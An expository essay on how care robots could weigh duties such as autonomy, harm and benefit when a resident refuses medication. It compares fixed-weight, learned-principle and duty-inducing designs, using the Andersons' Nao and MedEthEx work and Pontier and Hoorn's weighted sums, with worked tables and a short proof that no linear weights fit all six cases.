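# Fixed weighted duties or self-derived principles: how a care robot could decide what is right

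## The decision a care robot faces and the ways to design it

A care robot is a machine that helps an old, ill or disabled person with daily life. The field of machine ethics studies how such a machine could take moral considerations into account when it acts. This is hard even in a small case. Suppose a robot in an assisted-living home brings a resident her medication and she refuses it. The robot can accept her answer, remind her again later, or notify a nurse. No human approves the choice before the robot acts, so its designers must have given it some way to choose.

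Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes an early attempt at this problem by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who programmed a small humanoid robot called Nao. In their analysis, the robot has three duties when the resident refuses her medication: to help her get its benefits, to prevent harm from missing it, and to respect her right as a competent adult to decide for herself. The robot violates the third duty if it reminds her too often or notifies the nurse too soon, and it may violate the other two if it waits too long.

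The right answer depends on the facts. If the tablet eases mild hay fever, refusing it does the resident little harm and the robot should leave her alone. If a missed dose puts her in danger by evening, somebody ought to know before then. The right answer can also change with time, so it can be right to accept her refusal at ten and notify the nurse about it at four.

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, that declining to act is itself a choice with a moral side. In the medication case, a robot that does nothing after a refusal has accepted it, and one that calls the nurse after every refusal never takes the resident's word as final. So even if designers follow the Andersons, who think machines should not decide autonomously where ethicists disagree about the answer, they must still choose what the robot does after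 a refusal.

### What care robots do in 2026

Most care robots now in use never face such a choice. *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a September showcase in Seoul where developers presented a robot that steadies patients on the way to the bathroom and climbs 100-millimetre steps, a capsule-style shower chair, a portable feeding unit and a bed that shifts a patient's posture to prevent pressure sores. Each machine does one physical job. *How large is China's companion robot market?*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes robots with a more social role at a nursing home in Shenzhen, where they lead tai chi, play chess, listen to residents' stories and fold clothes. A robot has some room to improvise in conversation, but it rarely has to choose between a resident's wishes and her health while playing chess or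 folding clothes.

The closest real counterpart to the medication case is a wheeled robot in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes how a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting the robot, Stretch 4, with Brian Marquis, who has a brain injury and dementia, and his wife Brenda. Several times a day the robot rolls into the living room. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, tells him to answer yes or no, and plays an exercise video if he agrees. It also reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine. In all of this the robot follows a programmed care protocol, and a copy hangs on the couple's wall.

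That protocol contains some moral judgement. The prompts to wash, for example, start only once Brian has gone into the bathroom, which seems considerate. But people made that judgement in advance, and the robot carries it out. WORLD's *A robot for grandma* says that the caregiving robots on sale can perform only the tasks that someone has programmed them for. In a classification by the philosopher James Moor, which Tolmeijer and colleagues summarise, such machines are at most "implicit ethical agents". Their makers have built them with safety in mind, but their software contains no ethics. To weigh a refusal, a robot would need to be an "explicit ethical agent", which has moral premises in its programming and uses them to decide.

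Two details of the Durham case make the question more practical than the state of the market suggests. Brenda Marquis now leaves her husband, Brian, alone with the robot while she shops for groceries, so for hours nobody is there to take over a decision. Brian also has dementia, whereas the Andersons' case assumes a competent adult. This makes it harder to decide how much his "no" should count, and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't address that problem. His wishes still matter despite the diagnosis. Emmer De Albuquerque Green stresses in *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?* that people value choice and control over their lives, including over the technology in them.

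### Obligations that can give way

Nearly all the work on this problem borrows its vocabulary from W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross, a British philosopher, thought that moral life contains several basic obligations, with no single principle behind them. He called each a prima facie duty, meaning an obligation that binds unless a stronger one overrides it. His example is a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose. If you could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise, you should break it, but the promise still counts and you ought to make it up to your friend afterwards. A prima facie duty is a real feature of the situation that counts for or against an act, whether or not it settles the matter. Ross apologised for the Latin because it suggests a first impression that might be mistaken.

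He listed seven such duties, "without claiming completeness or finality":

- fidelity, or keeping promises, including implicit ones such as the undertaking not to lie;
- reparation, or making good the wrongs one has done;
- gratitude, or returning services that others have done one;
- justice, or seeing that people get happiness in proportion to merit;
- beneficence, or improving the condition of others;
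- self-improvement, or improving one's own character and understanding;
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others.

Ross went on to argue that justice and self-improvement are parts of a general duty to produce good, which is why Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* credits him with five basic duties. He also considered non-maleficence a stronger duty than beneficence, since we don't normally think it right to kill one person to keep another alive.

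Ross held that when duties conflict, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. He did not think this balance could be calculated, though a programmer might read it as a sum. For comparing the strength of these obligations, he wrote, "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down". He compared judging an act to judging a poem, where you may be sure of particular beauties and defects and still be unable to deduce from them how good the poem is. We have to make a considered judgement about the particular case, which Ross called highly fallible but the only guide we have.

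One of Ross's own examples shows how much this leaves open. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Ross thought it clear that you should keep the promise, and equally clear that a much greater difference could justify breaking it, but he never said how much greater. A person may manage well enough without that number, but somebody has to program it into a robot.

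Philosophers criticised this gap long before engineers did. John Rawls called a theory with many principles and no criteria for weighing them "half a conception". Ross had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most good, also fall back on opinion, because they have no method for comparing a gain in knowledge with a gain in pleasure. This is a fair point against utilitarians, but it doesn't help anyone who has to build a robot. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) also worry, in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, that someone who settles conflicts by intuition can rationalise whatever he feels like doing. A robot, by contrast, has no intuitions to consult unless people find a way to give it some.

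In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed a shorter list of four principles for medicine: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. Anderson and colleagues write that the last three are also on Ross's list, and that respect for autonomy reflects a move away from the paternalism of older medical practice. The medication case involves the first three principles. Justice becomes relevant when two residents want the same robot or television remote at the same time. Care ethics, a rival view, starts from the relationship between carer and cared-for rather than from a list of principles.

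Respect for autonomy is the least obvious of the four, because not every refusal is an autonomous decision. Anderson and colleagues give three conditions. The patient must understand her situation and the likely consequences of forgoing treatment. She must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears that will probably pass. A resident who refuses because she wrongly believes she has already taken the tablet does not meet the first condition. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* includes probing for and ensuring understanding in its summary of the principle. A robot may therefore be respecting the resident's autonomy when it asks why she is refusing, but it undermines that autonomy if it merely repeats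 the reminder.

Beauchamp and Childress do not rank their principles, although readers often assume that autonomy comes first. Users of the framework are meant to specify the principles and balance them. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) defines specification as adding concrete content to a general principle, and balancing as working out the relative weight of principles that conflict. The bioethicists K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected, in a passage that *Compassionate Principlism* quotes, that there is "no unified guide to action" because no theory ties the principles together. Beauchamp allows several ways of resolving a conflict, including a procedure, an authority, or a further principle from outside the framework. He adds that using the principles skilfully takes judgement, which depends on character and moral insight. This is sensible advice for a doctor but of little use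 to a programmer.

### Who supplies what the philosophers left out

To decide the medication case, a robot needs a set of duties, a scale for each duty, and priorities among them. The scale lets the robot give an action a duty score, a number for how far the action satisfies or violates that duty. The priorities determine which duty takes precedence when the scores favor different actions. The designs researchers have proposed differ in how many of these three components people write by hand.

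| Design | Duties | Scales | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight | people choose them | people choose them | people set them, as numerical weights |
| Learned-priority | people choose them | people choose them | the system learns them from judged cases |
| Duty-inducing | the system infers them | the system infers them | the system infers them |

In a fixed-weight design, the designers set the weight of each duty before anyone uses the robot. They might decide, for example, that preventing harm counts twice as much as providing a benefit. The robot scores each possible action (accepting, reminding or notifying) on every duty, multiplies each score by that duty's weight, and takes the action with the highest total. If it notifies the nurse too readily, someone has to change the weights.

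A learned-priority design starts from the same duties and scales but has no preset weights. People give the system training cases, each pairing a situation with a human judgment of the right action. The system then looks for a decision principle that fits these cases, which is an explicit rule for when one action is ethically preferable to another. MedEthEx, a 2006 program by Anderson and colleagues, used this approach on a dilemma similar to the medication case, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The dilemma allowed 18 possible cases. The program learned a principle from four of them that also covered the other 14.

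A duty-inducing design leaves out the list of duties too. People describe situations by their ethically relevant features, the aspects of an action that count for or against it, such as harm or benefit, and say which action was right. The system then infers which duties would account for those judgments, how finely to grade each duty and which one prevails. The designers don't specify that autonomy matters, so the system's principle would include a duty to respect the resident's refusal only if the cases required one.

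The designs fall along a scale that roughly matches an older distinction in machine ethics. In the scheme of Allen, Smit and Wallach, which Tolmeijer and colleagues apply to 48 systems, a top-down approach translates existing human knowledge, such as an ethical theory, into rules for the machine. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns how to act from correctly labelled examples, and a hybrid combines the two. Top-down systems behave predictably, but their builders can lose or distort part of a loosely worded principle when they turn it into code. Bottom-up systems may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those in their training data. A fixed-weight robot is entirely top-down, and a learned-priority robot is a hybrid. A duty-inducing robot is nearer the bottom-up end, but not quite at it, because people still choose and describe the situations.

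People also judge the cases a robot learns from, which the phrase "deriving its own principles" can hide. So far the phrase has meant generalising from human judgements. The algorithm in Scientific American worked from cases in which humans had already decided what was right, and it did so while the designers were still writing the software. The robot itself only applied the finished principle. Other early proposals mentioned in the article relied on people just as heavily. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed mining the web for what people had considered acceptable, and in 2006 Marcello Guarini suggested training neural networks on existing cases. MedEthEx could learn a principle only to the extent that ethicists agreed about the cases, as its makers acknowledged. A robot that learns its principles still depends on human judgement, but people provide it by judging examples instead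 of writing down weights.

Three properties matter in comparing the designs. Tractability is how far people can build, run and check a design with the time, data and computing power they have. Transparency is how far a resident, a nurse or an inspector can find out why the robot did what it did. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for the robot's decision and has the power to put it right.

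## From what the robot senses to duty scores

Every design that scores duties has to turn the situation into numbers before it can weigh those duties. If a resident says "not now, dear" to the robot holding her tablets, the program needs one number for how far calling the nurse would violate her autonomy and another for how much harm the call might prevent.

An eldercare version of the Nao robot provides one way to get such figures. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson developed it with the roboticist Vincent Berenz and described it in papers from 2017 and 2018. The Andersons' earlier robot handled medication reminders, whereas this one has to choose what to do next at any point in the day, including when to recharge.

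### From perceptions to a ranked list

Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out the program step by step. It starts from ten perceptions, each either true or false: low battery, fully charged, medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication, no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged, warned, and ignored warning. Some of these depend on sensors, and some on information that people enter beforehand, such as a doctor's orders. The robot can do six things:

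- charge its battery;
- remind the patient that a medication is due, and bring it to her;
- engage a patient who has not moved for some time;
- warn her that it will notify an overseer if she refuses the medication or does not respond;
- notify the overseer if the warning gets no positive response;
- seek a task, which means going back to a waiting position when there is nothing to do.

Seven duties apply to these actions. The robot should honour commitments, maintain its own readiness, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to her, minimise non-interaction, respect her autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. Readiness counts as a duty because a robot with a flat battery can't keep any of its other obligations, though it would look odd on Ross's list.

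A decision tree turns the perceptions into duty scores through a branching series of yes-or-no tests, and each path through the tree ends in a score for every action on every duty. The tree generalises from example situations that the project's ethicist scored, so the scores are based on one person's judgments. A score of 1 means the action satisfies the duty to some degree, and 2 means it does so to a high degree. Negative scores grade violations in the same way, and 0 means the action neither satisfies nor violates the duty.

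The result is a table with a row for each action. The one below comes from *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, slides that Anderson, Anderson and Berenz presented in 2017. Its scores are for the moment a reminder comes due. It omits non-interaction and immobility, on which every action scores 0.

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Respect autonomy |
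|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To rank the actions, the program compares them in pairs. For each duty, it subtracts one action's score from the other's to get the duty difference, Δ. It then checks these differences against a decision principle that it learned from ethicists' verdicts. For example, "remind" scores 2 higher than "seek task" on commitments (1 minus −1), 2 lower on good (−1 minus 1), and the same on every other duty.

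The principle has ten clauses, and one action is preferable to another if it meets every condition in at least one of them. One clause requires a lead of at least 1 on commitments and no shortfall on harm or immobility. It allows a shortfall of up to 2 on good and up to 3 on readiness, and any difference on autonomy or non-interaction. Reminding meets these conditions. It is preferable to the other four actions under the same clause, and none of them is preferable to reminding under any clause, so the robot reminds the patient.

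Now suppose she refuses. Liao and colleagues print the table for a fully charged robot that has given its reminder and had a refusal. Only two columns differ from the slide:

| Action | Honour commitments: reminder due → refused | Minimise harm: reminder due → refused |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 → 0 | 0 → −1 |
| Remind | 1 → −1 | 0 → −1 |
| Engage | −1 → 0 | 0 → −1 |
| Warn | −1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Notify | −1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
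| Seek task | −1 → 0 | 0 → −1 |

The robot has already kept its commitment to remind her, and missing the medication now counts as a harm that a warning or a call to the overseer could reduce. "Warn" comes first and "notify" second, because both score 1 on harm but warning her interferes less with her autonomy (−1 against −2). "Remind" falls from first place to last. The principle is the same, but the robot's new perceptions have changed the scores and therefore the action it chooses.

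Some changes in the table matter less. In a variant with a low battery, charging rises from 1 to 2 on readiness, while reminding and engaging fall to −2, but warning the patient still comes first.

### What the robot's trials could show

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* that they put the method into both a simulated robot and a real one. The Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values* describes how Berenz, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, embedded the program in the physical Nao. The chain from perception to ranked action therefore exists in working hardware, which is not true of most proposals for ethical machines.

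But Liao and colleagues say that this version of the program assumes all its perceptions are facts, and that perceptions are unreliable in many cases. If the robot marks "refused medication" as true, the program uses that in its ranking, whether the resident said no, said "in a minute" or was talking to the television. A trial of the ranking can succeed without measuring how often the robot identifies a refusal correctly.

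Liao and colleagues propose a partial remedy. In the low-battery variant, the robot at first perceives its battery as both low and fully charged, which can't be true. They add a perception for an abnormal battery and rules that make the program drop "fully charged" and keep "low battery". This catches a false reading when it conflicts with another reading, so it would usually miss a misheard refusal, which rarely conflicts with anything else the robot perceives.

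The ten perceptions include the patient's refusal, but not why she refused, whether she understood the consequences, or what the tablet was for. The decision tree has no other input, so neither the simulated nor the physical robot could assess whether a refusal was autonomous.

### Getting the scores from a person

MedEthEx, the 2006 program that advised health workers about refusals of treatment, obtained its duty scores by asking the user questions about the case. Each answer led to another question, a duty score, or a request for more information. The interface then passed the complete set of scores to the program's decision procedure. Health workers could answer questions about the patient without choosing the scores themselves, such as whether he understood what would happen without the treatment and whether pain or fear was driving his decision.

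A nurse can find these things out in ways that the Nao robot can't. She can ask a follow-up question, remember what the patient was like last week, or phone his daughter. She can also say that she doesn't know, whereas the robot's perceptions can only be true or false. But this requires someone to be there to answer, and a care robot is most useful when no one is around. Two nurses may also answer differently about the same patient, and then the program will score the same refusal differently.

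The two routes combine fairly naturally, with people answering the slow-changing questions in advance and the robot sensing the rest. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Autonomy favours pouring it, and the duty to prevent harm may count against it. Suppose the doctor has told the robot to contact her if the patient drinks more than a certain amount within a set number of hours, because that would suggest depression or interfere with his medication. The robot can easily count glasses and track the time, and the doctor has already made the hard judgment. This works for the harms she anticipated, but if the patient is drinking because his wife has just died, the robot will follow an instruction that the doctor wrote for a different situation.

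### Where the scores go wrong

The scales are coarse. In both of the Nao tables, reminding scores 0 on autonomy, even after the patient has heard a reminder and refused. Yet the Andersons' analysis of the medication case treats reminding too often as a violation of autonomy. Because "reminded" is either true or false, the program cannot distinguish a second reminder from a tenth. This does no harm here, because reminding ranks last for other reasons, but the table does not represent a resident's growing irritation.

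One step on a coarse scale can decide a case. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, tested a program with hand-set weights on cases from the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, using scores from −1 to 1 in half-point steps. One patient refuses a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours about its safety. Another refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, because he is convinced that being an outcast is his fate. The program scores both decisions as less than fully autonomous and as involving no harm. The benefit scores 0.5 for the medicine and 1 for the surgery, and because of that difference alone the program accepts the first refusal and challenges the second. Even then, the totals for the surgery case are only 0.04 for challenging the refusal and −0.04 for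 accepting it. It isn't obvious whether a painkiller that would let a resident sleep through the night should score 0.5 or 1.

Harm is harder to score than benefit in one respect, because the robot usually has to predict it. A missed tablet may do nothing, or it may put somebody in hospital. The Nao table records harm as a single number, so a near-certain headache and a small chance of a stroke could both score 1. If the prediction is wrong, improving the robot's priorities will not correct the decision.

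The table after the refusal shows why. Suppose the tablet is an essential heart drug, but the robot mistakes it for a trivial one and scores every action 0 on harm. Under the same ten learned clauses, "seek task" now ranks first, because it leads every other action by 2 on good and none of its shortfalls is large enough to matter. The robot therefore goes back to its waiting position. That would be right for a hay fever tablet, but the principle has no information about which tablet is involved.

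Hand-set weights fail in the same way. With a weight of 4 for harm, 2 for good and 1 for every other duty, the correct scores give warning the patient a total of 1, notifying the overseer 0, and every other action a negative total. If harm is scored 0 for every action, "seek task" totals 1 and everything else is negative. Raising the weight on harm, even to 400, would change nothing, because it multiplies a zero. More training cases wouldn't help a learned principle either. They could increase the importance it gives to harm, but they wouldn't supply the harm scores missing from the table.

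### Is the refusal really hers?

Autonomy is probably the hardest duty to score, and two of Pontier and Hoorn's cases show how much can depend on it. In both, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. One refuses out of an irrational fear of medication, the other because of long-standing religious beliefs. Buchanan and Brock would have the health worker try again to persuade the frightened patient but accept the religious patient's decision, because only the religious patient is deciding with full autonomy.

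The program reaches the same answers, with weights of 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for non-maleficence and 0.52 for beneficence. Trying again totals 0.76 in both cases. Accepting the refusal scores 0.5 on autonomy for the frightened patient and 1 for the religious one. A further rule adds 2 to the total of any action with the maximum autonomy score, so accepting the religious patient's refusal totals 1.70. But if someone mistakes the frightened patient's fear for a settled conviction and enters 1 instead of 0.5, accepting his refusal also totals 1.70. The program then accepts it, and he will probably die of a curable infection.

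The weights alone would not have produced this reversal. Without the added rule, accepting the refusal would total about −0.3 even with the wrong autonomy score, so the program would still try again. But Pontier and Hoorn needed the rule to stop the program from challenging the religious patient too. Because the rule protects fully autonomous refusals absolutely, the decision depends heavily on whether a refusal is scored as fully autonomous. The principle that MedEthEx learned has the same weakness, since it recommends challenging a refusal only when the decision is less than fully autonomous. Given the wrong autonomy score, it would also accept the frightened patient's refusal.

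Dementia makes that score even harder to assign, because a person's capacity to decide depends on the decision and the time. Someone may be able to refuse a bath but unable to understand what happens if she stops her blood thinner, and she may manage better in the morning than in the evening. A robot would miss these differences if it relied on a diagnosis entered once in its settings, or if it treated every clear "no" as a competent decision.

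The problem remains largely unsolved in robots now in use or on trial, such as the one in Durham with its yes-or-no prompts. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, by Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, describes a pilot study of Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot trained to help with conversation and emotional support. Eleven older adults and nine family care partners took part. A group of that size can show how people respond to such a robot, but it is too small to establish how often the robot would mistake distress for calm, or confusion for consent.

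Respess and colleagues have in mind people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline beyond what is normal for a person's age, which affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. Many can make most of their own decisions, and some will struggle with a few. Their autonomy may be harder for a robot to score than that of people with advanced dementia, because neither "fully autonomous" nor "not autonomous" is a safe default.

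## Fixed duties with fixed weights

Even if every duty score is right, someone still has to decide how much each duty counts. In a fixed-weight design, people set a few weights by hand, and anyone with the weights and the scores can check the robot's choice on paper.

Pontier and Hoorn's program is a good one to take apart, because they published all its scores along with the weights. Its total for an action is

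1 × autonomy + 0.74 × non-maleficence + 0.52 × beneficence

The order of the weights comes from a rule that the Andersons had reported as the consensus in medical ethics. A health worker should challenge a patient's refusal only if the patient is not deciding fully autonomously and the refusal involves either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. Pontier and Hoorn turned this rule into a ranking. Autonomy gets the highest weight because the other duties matter only when autonomy is incomplete. Non-maleficence gets more weight than beneficence because any harm can justify a challenge, whereas a loss of benefit has to be severe. But the rule supports only the order of the weights, and Pontier and Hoorn don't say how they arrived at the exact figures, such as 0.74 for non-maleficence.

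### Six refusals

Four of the six cases they took from Buchanan and Brock are already familiar: the frightened patient, the religious patient, the man who believes false rumours and the man with the growth on his face. In another, a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, but the complications it would prevent are unlikely to be severe. In the last, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer.

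The table lists each action's scores for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence, in that order. The totals are weighted sums, without the rule that adds 2 for full autonomy.

| Case | Scores: try again | Scores: accept | Total: try again | Total: accept | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Life-saving antibiotic, irrational fear | −0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, −1, −1 | 0.76 | −0.76 | try again |
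| 2. Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | −0.5, 1, 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 0.76 | −0.26 | accept |
| 3. Milder complications, religious belief | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.37 | accept |
| 4. Relief of symptoms, false rumours | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | −0.24 | 0.24 | accept |
| 5. Chemotherapy, denial of the cancer | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.13 | −0.13 | try again |
| 6. Facial surgery, resignation | −0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, −1 | 0.02 | −0.02 | try again |

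Some of these totals differ slightly from those Pontier and Hoorn printed, but none of the differences changes a verdict. Their figures are −0.8 for accepting in case 1, 0.26 and −0.26 in case 4, and 0.04 and −0.04 in case 6. In case 2 they give 1.70 for accepting after the program has added its 2, where the published weights yield 1.74.

The plain sum gives the same answer as the ethicists in five of the six cases. The exception is case 2, which made the extra rule necessary.

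### Why no weights fit all six

The obvious response is to adjust the weights, but no adjustment can work. Pontier and Hoorn don't give a proof of this, though one follows from their scores in a few lines. Keep the weight of autonomy at 1, and call the weights of non-maleficence and beneficence n and b. In the chemotherapy case, trying again has to win:

−0.5 + 0.5n + 0.5b > 0.5 − 0.5n − 0.5b, so n + b > 1

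When the religious patient refuses the life-saving antibiotic, accepting has to win:

1 − n − b > −0.5 + n + b, so n + b < 0.75

No two numbers can add up to both more than 1 and less than 0.75. Fixing autonomy's weight at 1 doesn't cause this contradiction, because multiplying all three weights by the same positive number doesn't change any comparison. Giving autonomy a weight of zero or less also contradicts the verdicts.

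The duty differences explain why. In the chemotherapy case, accepting the refusal scores 1 higher than trying again on autonomy and 1 lower on each of the other duties. In the religious case, it scores 1.5 higher on autonomy and 2 lower on each of the others. The difference on autonomy grows by half, while the opposing differences double. So any weighted sum in which harm and benefit together outweigh autonomy in the chemotherapy case must have them outweigh it by even more in the religious case. Buchanan and Brock disagree because they think a fully autonomous refusal settles the matter, whereas the weighted sum treats full autonomy as a somewhat larger amount of partial autonomy.

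Rejecting one of the verdicts could remove the contradiction. Pontier and Hoorn suspect that most laypeople might question a refusal of life-saving medicine, and that nobody would think it inhuman to do so. Anyone who agrees can keep the plain sum, which handles the other five cases. But the reason for overriding the religious patient should be a moral one, not just that his case doesn't fit the sum.

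### Repairing the sum

Pontier and Hoorn kept the verdict and added their 2-point rule. With the rule, accepting scores 1.74 in case 2 and trying again scores 0.76. They concede that needing this rule supports the Andersons' remark that linear weights are not expressive enough.

Changing the autonomy scale would have the same effect as the rule. Because autonomy has a weight of 1, adding 2 points to an action that scores 1 on autonomy is the same as scoring it 3. Any score above 2.02 would work for these six cases, because trying again totals 0.76 and accepting must also make up the 1.26 it loses on harm and benefit. The scale would jump from 0.5 for a partly autonomous decision to more than 2 for a fully autonomous one. People can therefore still write the duties, scales and weights by hand and match every verdict, but not with a linear sum on the original scale.

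Pontier and Hoorn could also do without weights. The consensus rule they started from already gives the right verdict in all six cases. The problems arose when they turned that rule, which contains "only if", "and" and "or", into a ranking, and then turned the ranking into three numbers.

The added rule also has drawbacks. Suppose a competent resident refuses a tablet in the morning, and by late afternoon the missed dose has become dangerous. If the program treats calling the nurse as a challenge to the refusal, it will accept the refusal both times, however great the harm. That may suit a hospital, where a doctor has already talked to the patient, but it is less reassuring when no person knows about the missed dose.

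Euthanasia raises a different problem. Pontier and Hoorn point out that a fully autonomous request to die would get the same scores as the religious refusal, although active euthanasia is illegal in many countries. The program would approve both. To separate them, designers would have to add another duty or exception. Pontier and Hoorn expect that a program advising medical staff may need further rules, worked out with ethicists and people from the field. Someone has to set each addition by hand and check it against all the others.

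### How far the weights can move

A small change in the weights would reverse the result for the facial surgery. The program recommends trying again only if beneficence has more than half the weight of autonomy, and 0.52 is barely more than half. If you lower it to 0.49, trying again totals −0.01 and accepting totals 0.01, so the program leaves the man with his growth. Raising autonomy from 1 to 1.05 also reverses the recommendation. It is hard to imagine an argument for giving beneficence a weight of 0.52 rather than 0.49.

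The six cases constrain the weight of non-maleficence much less. With the extra 2 points in place and the other weights unchanged, it could be anything from 0.49 to 1.22 without changing a verdict. The test therefore couldn't detect the mistake of setting it so low that harm counted for less than benefit, or so high that harm counted for more than autonomy.

Designers can reduce the fragility by choosing weights further from the values at which a verdict would change. With 0.8 for non-maleficence and 0.7 for beneficence, the program still gives all six verdicts and still ranks harm above benefit, and the smallest gap between two competing totals rises from 0.04 to 0.3. But this protects only the cases that somebody has thought to include, and a seventh could still produce nearly equal totals. Pontier and Hoorn report no test on cases beyond the six, and they added the extra rule to fit one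 of those. The match with the ethicists is therefore weak evidence of how the program would do with a new patient.

Weights that suit one place may also be wrong for another. Pontier and Hoorn note that staff on a post-natal ward loved a hospital robot called TUG, while staff on an oncology ward found it rude and annoying, and some kicked it. They add that even doctors disagree about how to rank values, and that the ranking can vary with the task, the carer's style and the patient's needs. If a manufacturer fixes the same weights for every customer, its robots will apply the same priorities in a rehabilitation ward and a hospice.

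One answer is to let people adjust the robot to its surroundings. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) proposes adjusting the robot's "character" and demonstrates this on a simulated eldercare robot. Pontier and Hoorn suggest adjusting how much morality counts. They think a program that advises medical staff should always follow the moral total, but a companion robot could treat moral goals more like its other goals, partly because people enjoy characters who are a little naughty. That may be harmless when the robot plays chess, but a robot that also brings heart tablets would need two settings and a reliable way to determine which one applies.

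### The additive fallacy

Philosophers had also found this weakness in sums. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) attacked the assumption that an act's moral status is "the net balance or sum" of the separate effects of individual factors (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*).

Kagan criticized a common kind of argument whose best-known example comes from the philosopher James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by while he dies. The second man seems no better than the first, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan replied that this follows only if a factor makes the same difference wherever it appears, as it would in a sum. Someone could describe another pair of cases that differ only in whether the man kills or lets die, and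 in which killing seems far worse. Kagan also asked why moral factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or in some other way.

The refusal cases suggest that this is a fair question. If the program multiplies the harm and benefit scores by 0 when a refusal is fully autonomous, and by 1 when it isn't, the original weights produce all six verdicts without any extra points. Autonomy still has a weight, but it also switches the other two duties on and off, which a plain sum can't do.

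Keeling proves the objection in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*. In his version of the additive model, each factor counts as 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. The model multiplies each value by the factor's weight and adds the results, and the act is justified if the total is high enough. Suppose there are two factors with equal weights. If only one is present, the total is zero. If zero is high enough, either factor alone justifies the act, so the model can't represent cases where both are needed. If zero is too low, both are always needed, so the model can't represent cases where either is enough. Giving the factors unequal weights doesn't solve the problem.

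A care robot will meet both patterns. Its designers may want it to call for help if a resident has fallen or has stopped responding, but to challenge a refusal only if the resident is confused and the refusal is dangerous. They could use a different threshold for each decision. Keeling objects that something other than the weight of the reasons is then helping to decide what one ought to do. This is a serious problem for a theory of what makes actions right, but for an engineer the threshold is one more number to choose, and the main concern is whether anyone has a good reason for choosing it.

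The best defence of adding up weighted factors is that its critics have added up the wrong ones. Keeling illustrates this with a bomb that goes off only if two switches are in opposite positions. You can't work out when to panic by weighting the position of each switch, but your reason to panic is the explosion, and the difficulty disappears once you count that directly. A care robot could face a similar problem with two tablets that are safe only in combination. No weights on "refused the first" and "refused the second" would make it raise the alarm only when the resident takes exactly one, but a single factor, "took one without the other", would.

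The same reply works for the six refusals. Replace the graded scores with three yes-or-no factors:

- the patient's decision is less than fully autonomous (weight 2);
- the refusal involves some harm (weight 1);
- the refusal involves a severe loss of benefit (weight 1).

As in Keeling's model, each factor counts as 1 if it is present and −1 if it isn't. The totals for cases 1 to 6 are 4, 0, −2, 0, 2 and 2. If the program tries again whenever the total is positive, it agrees with the ethicists in all six cases, using a sum with fixed weights and no special rule. The earlier contradiction therefore counts against adding those particular scores, but doesn't rule out addition in general. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues more generally that whether additivity matters depends on what one counts as the parts.

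This reply has drawbacks, though. The three factors come from the consensus rule, so a designer has to know how the duties interact before choosing factors that can simply be added. The new sum also leaves out the severity of the harm, so a headache and a death both count as "some harm". If the factors were regraded to tell them apart, the designer would again have to work out how autonomy and harm interact.

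### One duty instead of several

If the trouble comes from balancing duties, one solution might be to have only one. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that an artificial agent may eventually need only the duty to "satisfice expected welfare", where to satisfice is to choose an option that is good enough, whether or not it is the best. Its premises are that humans have this one overriding duty and that artificial agents have the same duties as humans.

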